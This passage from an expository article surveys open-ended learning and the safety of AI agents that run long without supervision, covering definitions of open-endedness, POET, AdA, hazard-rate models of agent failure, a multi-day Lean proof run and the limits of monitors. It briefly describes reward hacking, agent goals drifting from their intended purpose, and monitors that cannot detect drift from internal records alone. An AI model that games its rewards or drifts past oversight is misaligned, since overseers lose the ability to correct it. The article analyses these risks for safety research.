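# Open-Ended Learning and the Safety of AI Agents That Run Indefinitely Without Supervision

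## What open-ended learning is

Open-ended learning is an area of artificial intelligence research on systems that keep producing new things, such as designs, skills or problems to solve, instead of settling on a final answer. Its model is biological evolution, which has kept producing new kinds of organisms for billions of years. In ordinary machine learning, researchers pose a problem, an algorithm improves until it solves the problem or stalls, and the run ends. Work on an alternative began in the early 1990s with simulated worlds of competing computer programs, and has since moved on to simulated robots and language models. The field now overlaps with the practical work of developers who build agents that run for weeks, or with no planned end, while no person reviews what they do.

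An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps. It receives an observation, acts, and receives another observation that depends partly on what it did. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) represents an agent as a function that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. Researchers usually call this function a policy. For a simulated robot, the observations might be joint angles and the actions motor commands. For an agent that uses a computer, the observations might be web page text and the actions clicks and typed commands.

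*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In most modern work the policy is a neural network, and the algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Training usually proceeds in *episodes*, runs with a fixed end after which the agent's situation resets. An episode might be one game of Go or one attempt by a walking robot to cross rough ground.

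A *language model* is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its weights usually stay fixed after training, but its context, the text the model can read when it produces an answer, changes from one use to the next. Developers turn a language model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and adding the result of each action to the context before the model chooses the next one. Some developers also give the agent a memory, made up of files where it stores notes or working programs to read in later sessions.

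### Origins in artificial life

The idea of open-endedness in software comes largely from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike processes by building them. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copy themselves, with mutations, and compete for memory and processor time. Tierra has no scoring function to define a better program, so selection depends only on which programs survive. Ray thought this might allow a more open-ended kind of evolution. Tierra did produce an ecology with hosts and parasites, but as in similar digital worlds, novelty eventually ran out, and the system began to loop or stopped evolving.

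Russell Standish posed the resulting research question in 2003, in a phrase that Sigaud and colleagues later adopted: "under what conditions will an evolutionary system continue to produce novel forms". Researchers found it hard even to tell when a system had met this standard. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) recount in *Open-endedness* that Mark Bedau proposed a test in 1992 based on measurements called activity statistics, and that an artificial world named Geb later passed its most demanding version. But people watching worlds like Geb saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, and little else of interest. Stanley and colleagues suspect that part of the difficulty is that innovation is subjective, since bicycle gears, for example, are an innovation only where there are hills and people who care to climb them.

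Two of these researchers, Stanley and Lehman, had also pursued the idea without simulating ecosystems. Their algorithm, novelty search, ignores performance and selects the candidates that behave most differently from those already seen. Starting with two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that walked better, on average, than those produced by a conventional search that selected for walking. They think this is because the intermediate steps towards a good solution often look nothing like it, so an algorithm that rewards only visible progress discards them.

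### The definition in terms of novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the definition of open-endedness that later work most often borrows. The definition formalises a remark by Soros that an open-ended system surprises its observers, but "in a way that makes sense in retrospect".

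A system produces a sequence of *artifacts* $X_1, X_2, \ldots$, which can be any outputs that someone judges: aircraft designs, programs, successive versions of an agent. An *observer*, human or machine, has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ and uses a statistical model of them to predict a later artifact $X_T$. A loss function measures how wrong the prediction is. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error on artifact $T$ of an observer who has seen everything up to $t$. The system is **novel** if

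$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's model at any time $t$ and pick any future artifact; some still later artifact will be harder to predict. The system is **learnable** if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The observer's expected error in predicting any given artifact falls as the observer sees more of the history. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows a research laboratory's papers. The later a paper comes, the harder it is to predict from what the student knows today, but each paper the student reads makes the next one easier to predict.

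The standard case the definition has to exclude is a television that shows random noise, since no two frames are ever the same. The noise fails the novelty condition because every frame comes from the same distribution. A frozen model has the same expected error on the thousandth frame as on the hundredth, so later frames are no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the observer may be surprised indefinitely, but the noise fails the learnability condition. The old channels carry no information about the next one, so a longer history does not help the observer predict it.

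Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from it, while an engineering student would find it both novel and learnable. An oracle who already knew perfect play in Go would find no novelty in the successive versions of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. An average club player would find them novel but, past a certain point, too strange to learn from. Hughes and colleagues place one restriction on the observer, who must fix the loss function in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and find open-endedness in a sequence it had invented itself.

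### How much the definition lets in

An example that is not in their paper shows how permissive the two conditions are. Toss a coin repeatedly, moving a counter one step up for heads and one step down for tails, and let the artifacts be the counter's successive positions. This is a random walk. The best guess for any future position, in terms of squared error, is the last position seen. Between time $t$ and time $T$ the counter makes $T-t$ independent steps, each with mean zero, and the variances of independent steps add up. So

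$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = (T-t)\,\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one step, here equal to 1. An observer who has seen ten positions has an expected squared error of 10 on the twentieth position and 40 on the fiftieth: novelty holds. If the observer waits until the fifteenth position, the error on the twentieth falls from 10 to 5: learnability holds as well. A coin and a counter are therefore open-ended, and will remain so for as long as anyone keeps tossing.

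Nothing in the walk improves, and few people would call it interesting. Hughes and colleagues' definition handles interestingness through the loss function, since it treats the interesting features of an artifact as those the observer has decided are worth learning. Suppose an observer cares only whether the counter stands on an odd or an even number. Each toss switches it from one to the other, so after one look this observer can predict every later artifact perfectly, and the walk is no longer open-ended for this observer. This rescues the definition, but it also means that whoever chooses the observer and the loss has decided much of whether a system counts as open-ended before looking at it.

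Hughes and colleagues also sketch some variants. One replaces prediction error with the number of bits the observer needs to record an artifact. Another, which they describe as weaker and more practical, allows more history to raise the error on a particular run, provided that the probability of this stays below some small $\delta$. For the coin, this version is stricter. One more observed toss worsens the guess about a distant position roughly half the time, so the walk counts as open-ended when the error is averaged over runs, but not under this version for any small $\delta$.

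### Rival definitions

A year earlier, Sigaud and colleagues sought to isolate a single elementary property of open-ended processes. Under their definition, an observer considers a process open-ended if, after any time $t$, it will at some later time generate something new from that observer's perspective. The process must therefore run forever and produce infinitely many distinct outputs. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that this admits trivial cases. For a naive observer, an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3 and so on qualifies, as does one that aims for ever higher speeds approaching a maximum it never reaches. Under the 2024 definition, counting is not open-ended for an observer who has noticed the rule, because that observer's prediction error drops to zero. To exclude trivial cases, Sigaud and colleagues instead propose requiring either that the observer demand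 something "substantially new" or that the process generate new *kinds* of goal as well as new goals.

In 2014, Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that they considered necessary for open-ended evolution. As Hughes and colleagues summarise them, individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce; evolution must create new ways of meeting it; individuals must themselves decide how to interact with their world; and the way the system encodes individuals must not cap their complexity. These conditions concern the system's mechanism, so someone could check most of them by reading the source code. The 2024 conditions concern only the output, so they can apply to systems that do not evolve, but checking them requires an observer and a long wait.

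The most direct criticism is that neither novelty nor learnability has anything to do with getting better at something. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out that an agent can generate novel and learnable policies forever without acquiring information that improves its performance. They propose a quantity called the *bit-equivalent*. For a level of reward $\rho$,

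$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ge\rho} I(\theta;A),$$

which is the least information about the unknown environment $\theta$ that an agent's choice of action $A$ must carry in order to earn $\rho$ on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its reward growing in proportion to time, so that doing better always requires knowing more.

Their setting is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one option and receives a noisy reward. An environment with eight options cannot be open-ended, because three bits are enough to identify any option and learning more than that cannot help. Zhu and Van Roy then construct an open-ended environment with an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value that is negative on average but positive for about one switch in six. The agent may turn on any finite set and receives the sum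 of their values. Turning on unknown switches loses reward on average, but every good switch the agent identifies adds some, and there are always more to investigate. An algorithm that studies a fixed stretch of the row reaches a limit on its reward, which it can avoid by widening the stretch on a suitable schedule. The definition captures something the 2024 one misses, but so far it covers only bandits, where an action has no effect on the situation the agent faces next. That excludes nearly every agent anyone would want to apply it to.

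*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a shared artificial world, raises a more basic objection. Most definitions require researchers to specify in advance what they will measure, but open-ended systems produce kinds of novelty that nobody anticipated. This objection applies to the 2024 definition, whose loss function is fixed beforehand. The definition has nonetheless become a common reference point. *ROTATE* (2025) uses it to analyse a method for training agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts it as a framework for identifying risks.

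### POET: terrains and walkers that evolve together

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system at Uber AI Labs that invents problems while it solves them. The problems are two-dimensional obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls a two-legged walker. The run begins with flat ground and an untrained walker, and then repeats three operations:

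- *Mutate.* Courses whose walker scores at least 200 may produce altered copies, for example with wider gaps. POET discards a copy if the score on it falls outside the range from 50 to 300, which removes courses that are currently hopeless or trivial, and it gives priority to the most unusual of the rest.
- *Optimise.* Each walker trains on its own course.
- *Transfer.* POET periodically tries walkers on each other's courses, and a visitor that does better replaces the resident.

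A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. To test whether solving other problems first mattered, Wang and colleagues took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one, five times. The best scores on the three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers learned to walk to the first serious obstacle and stand still, because they lost 100 points if they fell over. This is good evidence that the other problems served as useful stepping stones, at least in a world this simple.

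Hughes and colleagues count POET as open-ended for a human who tries to predict the next courses or the walkers' skills. Mutation supplies the novelty, and the process is learnable because each mutation is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its present form. But the encoding limits which courses are possible. Stairs, for instance, can never have more than nine steps, and once the walkers can handle every terrain the encoding allows, POET can't produce new challenges for them. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), calls the original a foundation that had yet to balance creativity with optimisation. Its abstract also cites the limited problem space and the lack of a universal measure of progress.

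### XLand, AdA and the question of how long

DeepMind tried a far larger space of problems. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional environment in which a task combines a game, a world to play it in and a set of other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) added simple rules for how objects react with each other. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both may vanish and a new object appear. The agent often cannot see the rules and must experiment to discover them. The extended environment allows more than $10^{40}$ tasks. The often-quoted figure of 25 billion refers only to the pool from which the team drew training tasks, which combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

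At any given moment, most of those tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training system therefore estimates how far the agent falls short of what it could achieve on a task, keeps an archive of tasks where that gap is large, and replaces them as the agent improves. The tasks became more complex over time, although nobody programmed them to. The resulting agent, AdA, could improve at an unfamiliar task over a few attempts of 10 to 40 seconds each, about as fast as human players.

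Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of AdA saved during training as the artifacts, and a person trying to predict what the next version can do as the observer. New abilities kept appearing in an order that made sense. After about a month of training, the novelty began to level off, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and size of the network. They judge that AdA would almost certainly not have been open-ended if it had been trained with ten times the computation.

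They therefore distinguish two grades of open-endedness. A system is *finitely* open-ended with horizon $\tau$ if the conditions hold for an observer who watches until $\tau$, and *infinitely* open-ended if they hold however long the observer watches. AdA is finitely open-ended with a horizon of about a month. The coin-tossing walk is infinitely open-ended, which is awkward for the definition. No experiment can establish infinite open-endedness, because the experimenter would have to wait forever. Sigaud and colleagues noted the same problem with their own definition. Any practical claim that a system is open-ended should specify an observer and a length of time.

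### Language models, and language models with tools

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues argued that the language models of the day were not open-ended, using a version of the noisy television example. Developers train a model on a fixed collection of data. Since the model can learn the distribution of that data, an observer able to model the same data will eventually learn it too. From then on, the model's output varies only by chance and is no longer novel to that observer. A human reader may never reach that point, because the data cover more than a person can remember, so a model can seem open-ended to people but not to a more capable observer.

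They acknowledged two gaps in this argument. Developers retrain their models on new data, some of it from the models' own interactions with the world, so the data are not really fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, which could in principle supply new combinations of ideas without limit, provided that something outside the model checks which combinations are good.

The second gap applies to agents with memory and tools. Hughes and colleagues cite an early example, Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. A language model proposed tasks and wrote programs to carry them out, and the agent saved the working programs in a library for reuse. The model's weights never changed, but the agent's abilities depended on what it had already tried and how the game had responded. The fixed-data argument still applies to the model alone, but not to the whole agent, because the agent takes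 in information that was never in the training data. As with AdA, it is then an empirical question whether a given agent is open-ended, for which observers, and for how long before it levels off.

In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) argue that current systems are still far from open-ended learning. They accept that these systems are powerful at coding, proving theorems and long research tasks, but say that people still supply the framework within which they work. They describe a "vocabulary gap", the difficulty of inventing a lasting new concept comparable to *number* or *entropy*, and a "verifier gap", the difficulty of recognising that such a concept is worth keeping when existing tests cannot measure its value. They treat DreamCoder, a system that solves programming tasks and turns recurring fragments of its solutions into reusable functions, as a limited exception.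 Voyager's library seems similar. Cao and Yang's standard is much higher than the 2024 definition from Hughes and colleagues, which requires only that the artifacts stay novel and learnable to someone, whoever supplied the concepts. An agent could meet that definition for years by recombining ideas that humans gave it.

### Four properties that often travel together

Writers on this subject tend to use *open-ended*, *continually learning*, *long-running* and *unsupervised* interchangeably, but a system can have any one of these properties without the others.

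An open-ended system does not have to learn anything. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a person reading Wikipedia articles in a well-chosen order of increasing difficulty. The sequence is both novel and learnable for that reader until they reach the limits of their memory, even though the list of articles is static. If the session lasts an afternoon, the run is also short, and a human inspects every article.

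Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after deployment by changing its weights, memory or tools. For example, a robot arm might work a one-hour shift, watched by an operator, and retune its grip each time the belt switches between two kinds of box. It loses each setting when it adopts the other, so it keeps learning, but it only ever alternates between two behaviours. Sigaud and colleagues criticise an influential definition of continual reinforcement learning on these grounds, since an agent could satisfy it by switching among a finite set of policies forever. They reserve "lifelong learning" for agents that keep their old skills while acquiring new ones, though others use the term for reinforcement learning that lasts an agent's whole life. AdA, by contrast, was open-ended during training, but when the team tested it, they kept its weights fixed and reset its memory after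 every episode, so nothing it learned on one task carried over to the next.

A system can run for a long time without learning or producing anything new. The control program of a water-treatment plant, for example, may follow the same rules for ten years while staff on every shift review what it does.

Finally, a run is unsupervised when no person reviews the agent's actions, even if the task is short and routine. For example, a language-model agent with fixed weights and no memory that sorts a folder of invoices in ten minutes and then stops has run unsupervised if nobody checks the steps it took. This differs from "unsupervised learning" in machine learning, which means training on unlabeled data and can happen under constant human observation.

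## Why long runs without supervision raise separate safety problems

None of these four properties is dangerous in itself. The invoice agent can misfile at most one folder, and people can trust the water-treatment program for ten years because it follows the same rules on the last day as on the first. The worry is about systems that keep changing and run for a long time with nobody reviewing them. Developers usually test an AI system before release and assume that it will keep behaving as it did in the tests. There are four reasons to doubt this assumption for such systems. They concern the system's goals, how well people can predict it, how risk adds up over time, and the loss of outside correction.

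### Indirect goals

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish three things that are often all called "goals". The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter hopes to get, which normally includes nobody being harmed. The *explicit incentives* are what the search algorithm selects for. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn.

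In conventional machine learning, the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. Someone who wants an accurate classifier, for example, rewards accuracy. Even then, a system can score well on a measure while missing what the measure was meant to capture, which is called *reward hacking*. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. In open-ended search, the incentive is much further from the objective, because it is only a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something good. The designers of novelty search, for example, wanted robots that could walk, but selected for robots that behaved unlike their predecessors. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of such a search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but does not choose the products.

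Their main case is biological evolution, which they analyse as if someone had set it up with the ideal objective of producing beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was for organisms to survive and reproduce, which seems unrelated to intelligence, yet evolution produced human beings. Humans pursue things that led to survival and reproduction in their ancestors' environment, such as food and sex, rather than survival and reproduction as such. These agent incentives stopped matching the explicit incentive once the environment changed. People now use birth control, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

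Safety researchers often tell this story as a warning, but Ecoffet and colleagues also see a good side to it. They argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including love, justice and creativity, exists because humans could break away from what evolution selected for. A society that ruthlessly optimised itself for reproduction would discard these things as inefficient. So if the explicit incentive is only a crude proxy, tying agents tightly to it may be a mistake. This conflicts with much of AI safety research, where researchers try to get the objective right and make the agent follow it because they worry that a powerful agent bound to a slightly wrong objective might pursue it to disastrous lengths.

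The weakness of this case is that humans are judging the process that produced them. They approve of the values they ended up with, but agents with values that people find repellent would presumably approve of their own too. It is also a single case, and nobody knows how a second run of evolution would have turned out.

Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and only 30 generations of selection produced tame foxes. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage without solving the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that people can sometimes shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards, but should be humble about predicting what an intervention will do. Breeders inspect every generation and decide which animals reproduce. Nobody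 could do this with the toads after their release, and nobody does it during an unsupervised run.

A gap between explicit incentives and agent incentives can stay hidden as long as circumstances stay the same. While food was scarce, hunger served reproduction well, so a test under those conditions would not have revealed the gap. Circumstances change more over a longer run, and without a reviewer, nobody notices if the agent's behaviour stops serving its purpose.

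How often this happens is an empirical question, and Ecoffet and colleagues offered few confident recommendations. They proposed running an open-ended search for a fixed period, splitting it into copies with different random seeds and measuring how far the copies diverge. They also described the problem of selective discovery, which is how to find good outcomes in a space of possibilities without ever trying a catastrophic one. In 2020 they thought open-ended search in the real world was too expensive to be practical, so they expected agents to learn in simulation and saw most of the near-term risk in the transfer to reality. An agent with a web browser and a command line experiments in the real world from the start, so its failed experiments can do damage.

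### Predictions that expire

In the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, which first appeared in 2025, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues make a second argument, starting from the 2024 definition of open-endedness. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2026 as *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*.

Let $M_t$ be an observer's model after seeing all artifacts up to time $t$, and let $P_{M_t}(a)$ be the probability that the model gives to an artifact $a$. The novelty condition guarantees that for any future artifact $A_{t'}$ there is a still later one, $A_{t^*}$, on which the model has a higher expected loss. Sheth and colleagues assume that a lower loss corresponds to a higher predicted probability, as it does for the common cross-entropy loss, $-\log P$. They conclude that

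$$\forall t<t'\ \exists t^*>t':\quad \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t'})] > \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(A_{t^*})].$$

Whatever an observer knows today, an open-ended system will always go on to produce outputs that the observer considers less likely than the earlier ones. For example, a system that makes scientific discoveries may produce mostly harmless ones and a few that could help someone build a biological weapon, and nobody can tell at the start which discoveries it will make.

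The last step of the derivation needs correcting. The novelty condition compares average losses, and an average loss does not determine an average probability. Suppose the model gives the earlier artifact a probability of 0.5 in every run, and gives the later one 0.9 in seven runs out of ten and 0.01 in the other three. The later artifact has about twice the average loss (1.46 against 0.69) but a higher average probability (0.63 against 0.5). The conclusion holds for the average of $\log P$, but in that form it is the novelty condition with the sign reversed, so the derivation adds very little to the definition.

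An agent can also be unpredictable in its details without being dangerous. People can't predict the moves of a Go program that plays far better than they do, but they know it will only place stones on a board. To an observer who cares only about what kind of action the program takes, it is not open-ended, however original its play. Safety depends on whether the novelty extends to features that can cause harm. The interface rules this out in Go, but it is much harder to rule out for an agent that designs molecules, or one that can run any command on a networked computer.

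Learnability, the other half of the definition, is a further reply to the argument, because an observer who has seen more of the history can better predict any given artifact. In the coin-tossing walk described earlier, an observer who stopped watching after toss 10 has an expected squared error of 90 when predicting the position after toss 100, while one who watched the first 99 tosses has an expected squared error of only 1. Predictability therefore falls most for observers who stop watching, which makes the argument a rather weak objection to open-ended systems in general but a good reason not to leave them unsupervised.

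Even constant attention may not be enough, though. Learnability compares how well a longer and a shorter history predict the same artifact, and doesn't limit the error in predicting the next one. If the steps of the walk tend to get larger, with a variance of 1 for the first step, 2 for the second and so on, both conditions still hold, but even an observer who has watched the first 99 steps has an expected squared error of 100 on the next position. Sheth and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that open-ended AI may produce novelty faster than society can interpret it. Among other remedies, they propose a budget for novelty or complexity that limits how much one artifact may differ from the last. In the example, this would cap the size of the steps.

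Their most practical point is that a safety test result may stop being valid as the system adapts, and that good behaviour in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones the system creates for itself. They therefore want evaluation to continue throughout a run. Automatic monitors that use few resources would screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable reviewers that use more.

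They also claim that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural but support it only with examples, not a proof. In drug discovery, for instance, safety requires slower and more conservative exploration, while in games, developers can accept weaker safety guarantees because less is at stake. These examples show that people often face the trade-off, but not that it is unavoidable. A faster and more accurate way of checking outputs might let a developer improve all three at once.

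### Risk that adds up over time

Time alone can make a system riskier to leave running, even if the system never changes. Let the *hazard rate* $h(t)$ be the chance per unit of time of a first serious failure, given that none has happened yet, and let $S(t)$ be the probability of no failure up to time $t$. In each short interval $dt$, this probability falls by $h(t)\,S(t)\,dt$. Since $S(0)=1$, it follows that

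$$S(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right),$$

which becomes $e^{-hT}$ when the hazard rate is constant.

Suppose an agent has one serious failure per 1,000 hours on average. It then has a 99.9% chance of getting through an hour without one, a 97.6% chance for a day and a 49% chance for a month. For a year (8,760 hours), the chance is $e^{-8.76}$, or about 0.016%. A developer who tests this agent for an hour will almost certainly see no serious failure. To have a 99% chance of getting through a year, the agent would have to average about one serious failure per century.

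The chance that an agent running forever never fails is $\exp(-\int_0^\infty h(t)\,dt)$, where $h(t)$ is the hazard rate. This chance is greater than zero only if the integral, which is the total hazard, is finite. The total hazard is infinite for any constant rate above zero, and for some falling rates too. Suppose the rate starts at one failure per 1,000 hours and falls in proportion to $1/(1+t/1000)$, with $t$ in hours. The total hazard after $T$ hours is then $\ln(1+T/1000)$, which grows without limit. The chance of no failure is about 10% after one year and 1% after ten, and it approaches zero. If the rate instead falls in proportion to $1/(1+t/1000)^2$, the total hazard never exceeds 1, and the agent has a chance of $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of never failing. An indefinite run therefore has a chance of staying safe only if something keeps reducing the hazard rate fast enough.

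The philosopher Toby Ord first applied this model to AI agents in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which analysed results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in programming and related fields, and recorded how long each took skilled humans. The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people 59 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that took 15 minutes. A constant hazard rate predicts that the second figure should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32$ of the first. The observed ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. On this model an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If its half-life is one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing a task that takes two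 days. A possible explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, an error in any step ruins the whole task, and agents were not good at recovering from their errors.

Ord measures time by how long a human would need to do the task, not by elapsed time, and the failures he counts are unfinished tasks, not accidents. An agent can fail at a task without harming anyone, or complete it by harmful means. His results therefore support the form of the calculation but provide no estimate of how often agents do something dangerous.

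Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, $S(t)=\exp[-(t/\lambda)^k]$, in which the hazard rate falls over time if $k$ is below 1. Every AI model had a $k$ below 1, with leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9, while humans had 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), found this convincing. The formula gives the following chances of success, where the first column compares a task with the length at which the agent or person succeeds half the time:

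| Task length | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Many AI agents ($k=0.6$) | Humans ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth as long | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 times as long | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 100 times as long | practically 0 | 0.002% | 2% |

If the hazard rate falls over time, agents are much more likely to complete long tasks than Ord first thought, but high reliability on short tasks is harder to reach. An agent that runs forever will still eventually fail in this model, because the total hazard, $(T/\lambda)^k$, grows without limit for any positive $k$, including the value for humans.

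There are also reasons to doubt that the hazard falls during a run at all. METR's data compare different tasks of different lengths, so they do not show at what point in a task an agent went wrong. As Hamilton notes, longer tasks also tend to be harder, and the data cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The curve METR uses fits about as well as the Weibull, with each fitting better for seven models, but the two differ greatly at the extremes. According to Ord, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve.

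The average failure rate among a group of agents can also fall without any agent becoming safer, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Suppose half of a company's agents fail once per 100 hours and the other half once per 10,000 hours. At first, the average rate is about one failure per 200 hours. After 500 hours, nearly all the less reliable agents have failed, and the average rate among the agents still running is about one failure per 5,900 hours.

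The risk of error may sometimes rise during a long run. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. A model that did reason first stayed relatively accurate over 100 turns.

### Catching errors: the eleven-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The calculation above treats the first failure as final, but errors can sometimes be caught before they do harm. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and the new task was to write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents worked largely autonomously for eleven days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including about 29,500 intermediate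 theorems that the final proof uses. The only mathematical guidance humans gave was occasional remarks about what to do next, such as a request to finish a theorem of Mazur's soon.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. In the successful run, the agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared graph of all the statements and the links between them, so they could see what to prove next. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true.

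The agents still made many mistakes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, reports that on the ninth day the agents found a false statement in one branch of the proof, corrected it and finished the branch in less than three hours. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it had reasoned through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the lemma. About an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent discovered that it had approved another false statement.

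None of these mistakes could make the final theorem wrong. Other proofs might rely on a false statement, but the theorem does not count as proved until every statement it depends on has a proof, and a sound proof checker will not accept a proof of something false. A false statement can therefore only waste time. Because Prove2Me checks each proof separately, the team also recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single project. The build would fail if it used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. The team then checked the proof again with an independently written version of Lean's core.

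These extra checks were worthwhile, because proof checkers have bugs too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short, bogus proof that Lean displayed as correct. The proof exploits a function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. These results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside Lean's core, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The bogus proof also needed a fourth axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler, so Anthropic's build would have rejected it.

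Few tasks have a test as good as this one. Lean's check is nearly always correct and finishes before anyone relies on the result, but it covers only the proof. If an agent had deleted someone's files or attacked another computer while working on Mazur's theorem, Lean would still have accepted the proof. The run is strong evidence that agents can produce correct work over many days with little supervision when an exact test exists, but it provides much less evidence about how they behave while doing that work.

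When checks are imperfect, risk still accumulates, though more slowly. Li and colleagues divide a run into units of work, such as one round of editing and testing a program. If each unit is correct with probability at least $p$, given that all earlier ones were, then $L$ units in a row are all correct with probability at least $p^L$. For this to stay above a target $\tau$, there can be at most

$$L^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln p} \right\rfloor$$

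units between checkpoints. With $p=0.95$ and $\tau=0.5$, that is 13 units. Without any checkpoints, the guaranteed chance of getting 100 units right is only 0.6%. If there is a checkpoint every 13 units that corrects 99% of faulty work, the risk that an error gets past at least one of them is at most 3.8%. That bound grows with the length of the run, however. The same formula gives 31% for 1,000 units and 98% for 10,000.

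### Isolation from outside correction

A checkpoint also needs information from outside the run's internal record. Li and colleagues point out that two runs can leave identical internal records even though only one has drifted from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same result for both, so it gets one wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Li and colleagues compare this to checking a bibliography, where a reference to an invented paper can look normal and the only way to find out is to search for the paper.

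*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the creators of POET) makes the stronger claim that no society of agents can combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from human correction, and constant safety. Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other.

They represent the agents' behaviour in round $t$ as a probability distribution $P_t$ over possible texts, and human safety standards as an ideal distribution $\pi^*$, which puts nearly all its probability on safe texts. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

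$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,P_t)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)},$$

which is zero if the two distributions match and becomes large if the agents rarely produce texts that the ideal favours. In each round the agents generate $N$ texts, possibly with a filter of their own, and train on the result. Isolation means that $\pi^*$ affects the agents' next state only through their present state, $\Theta_t$. A standard theorem of information theory then implies that

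$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, here the amount that the agents' state reveals about the human standard. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy cannot show more of the original than the first copy did.

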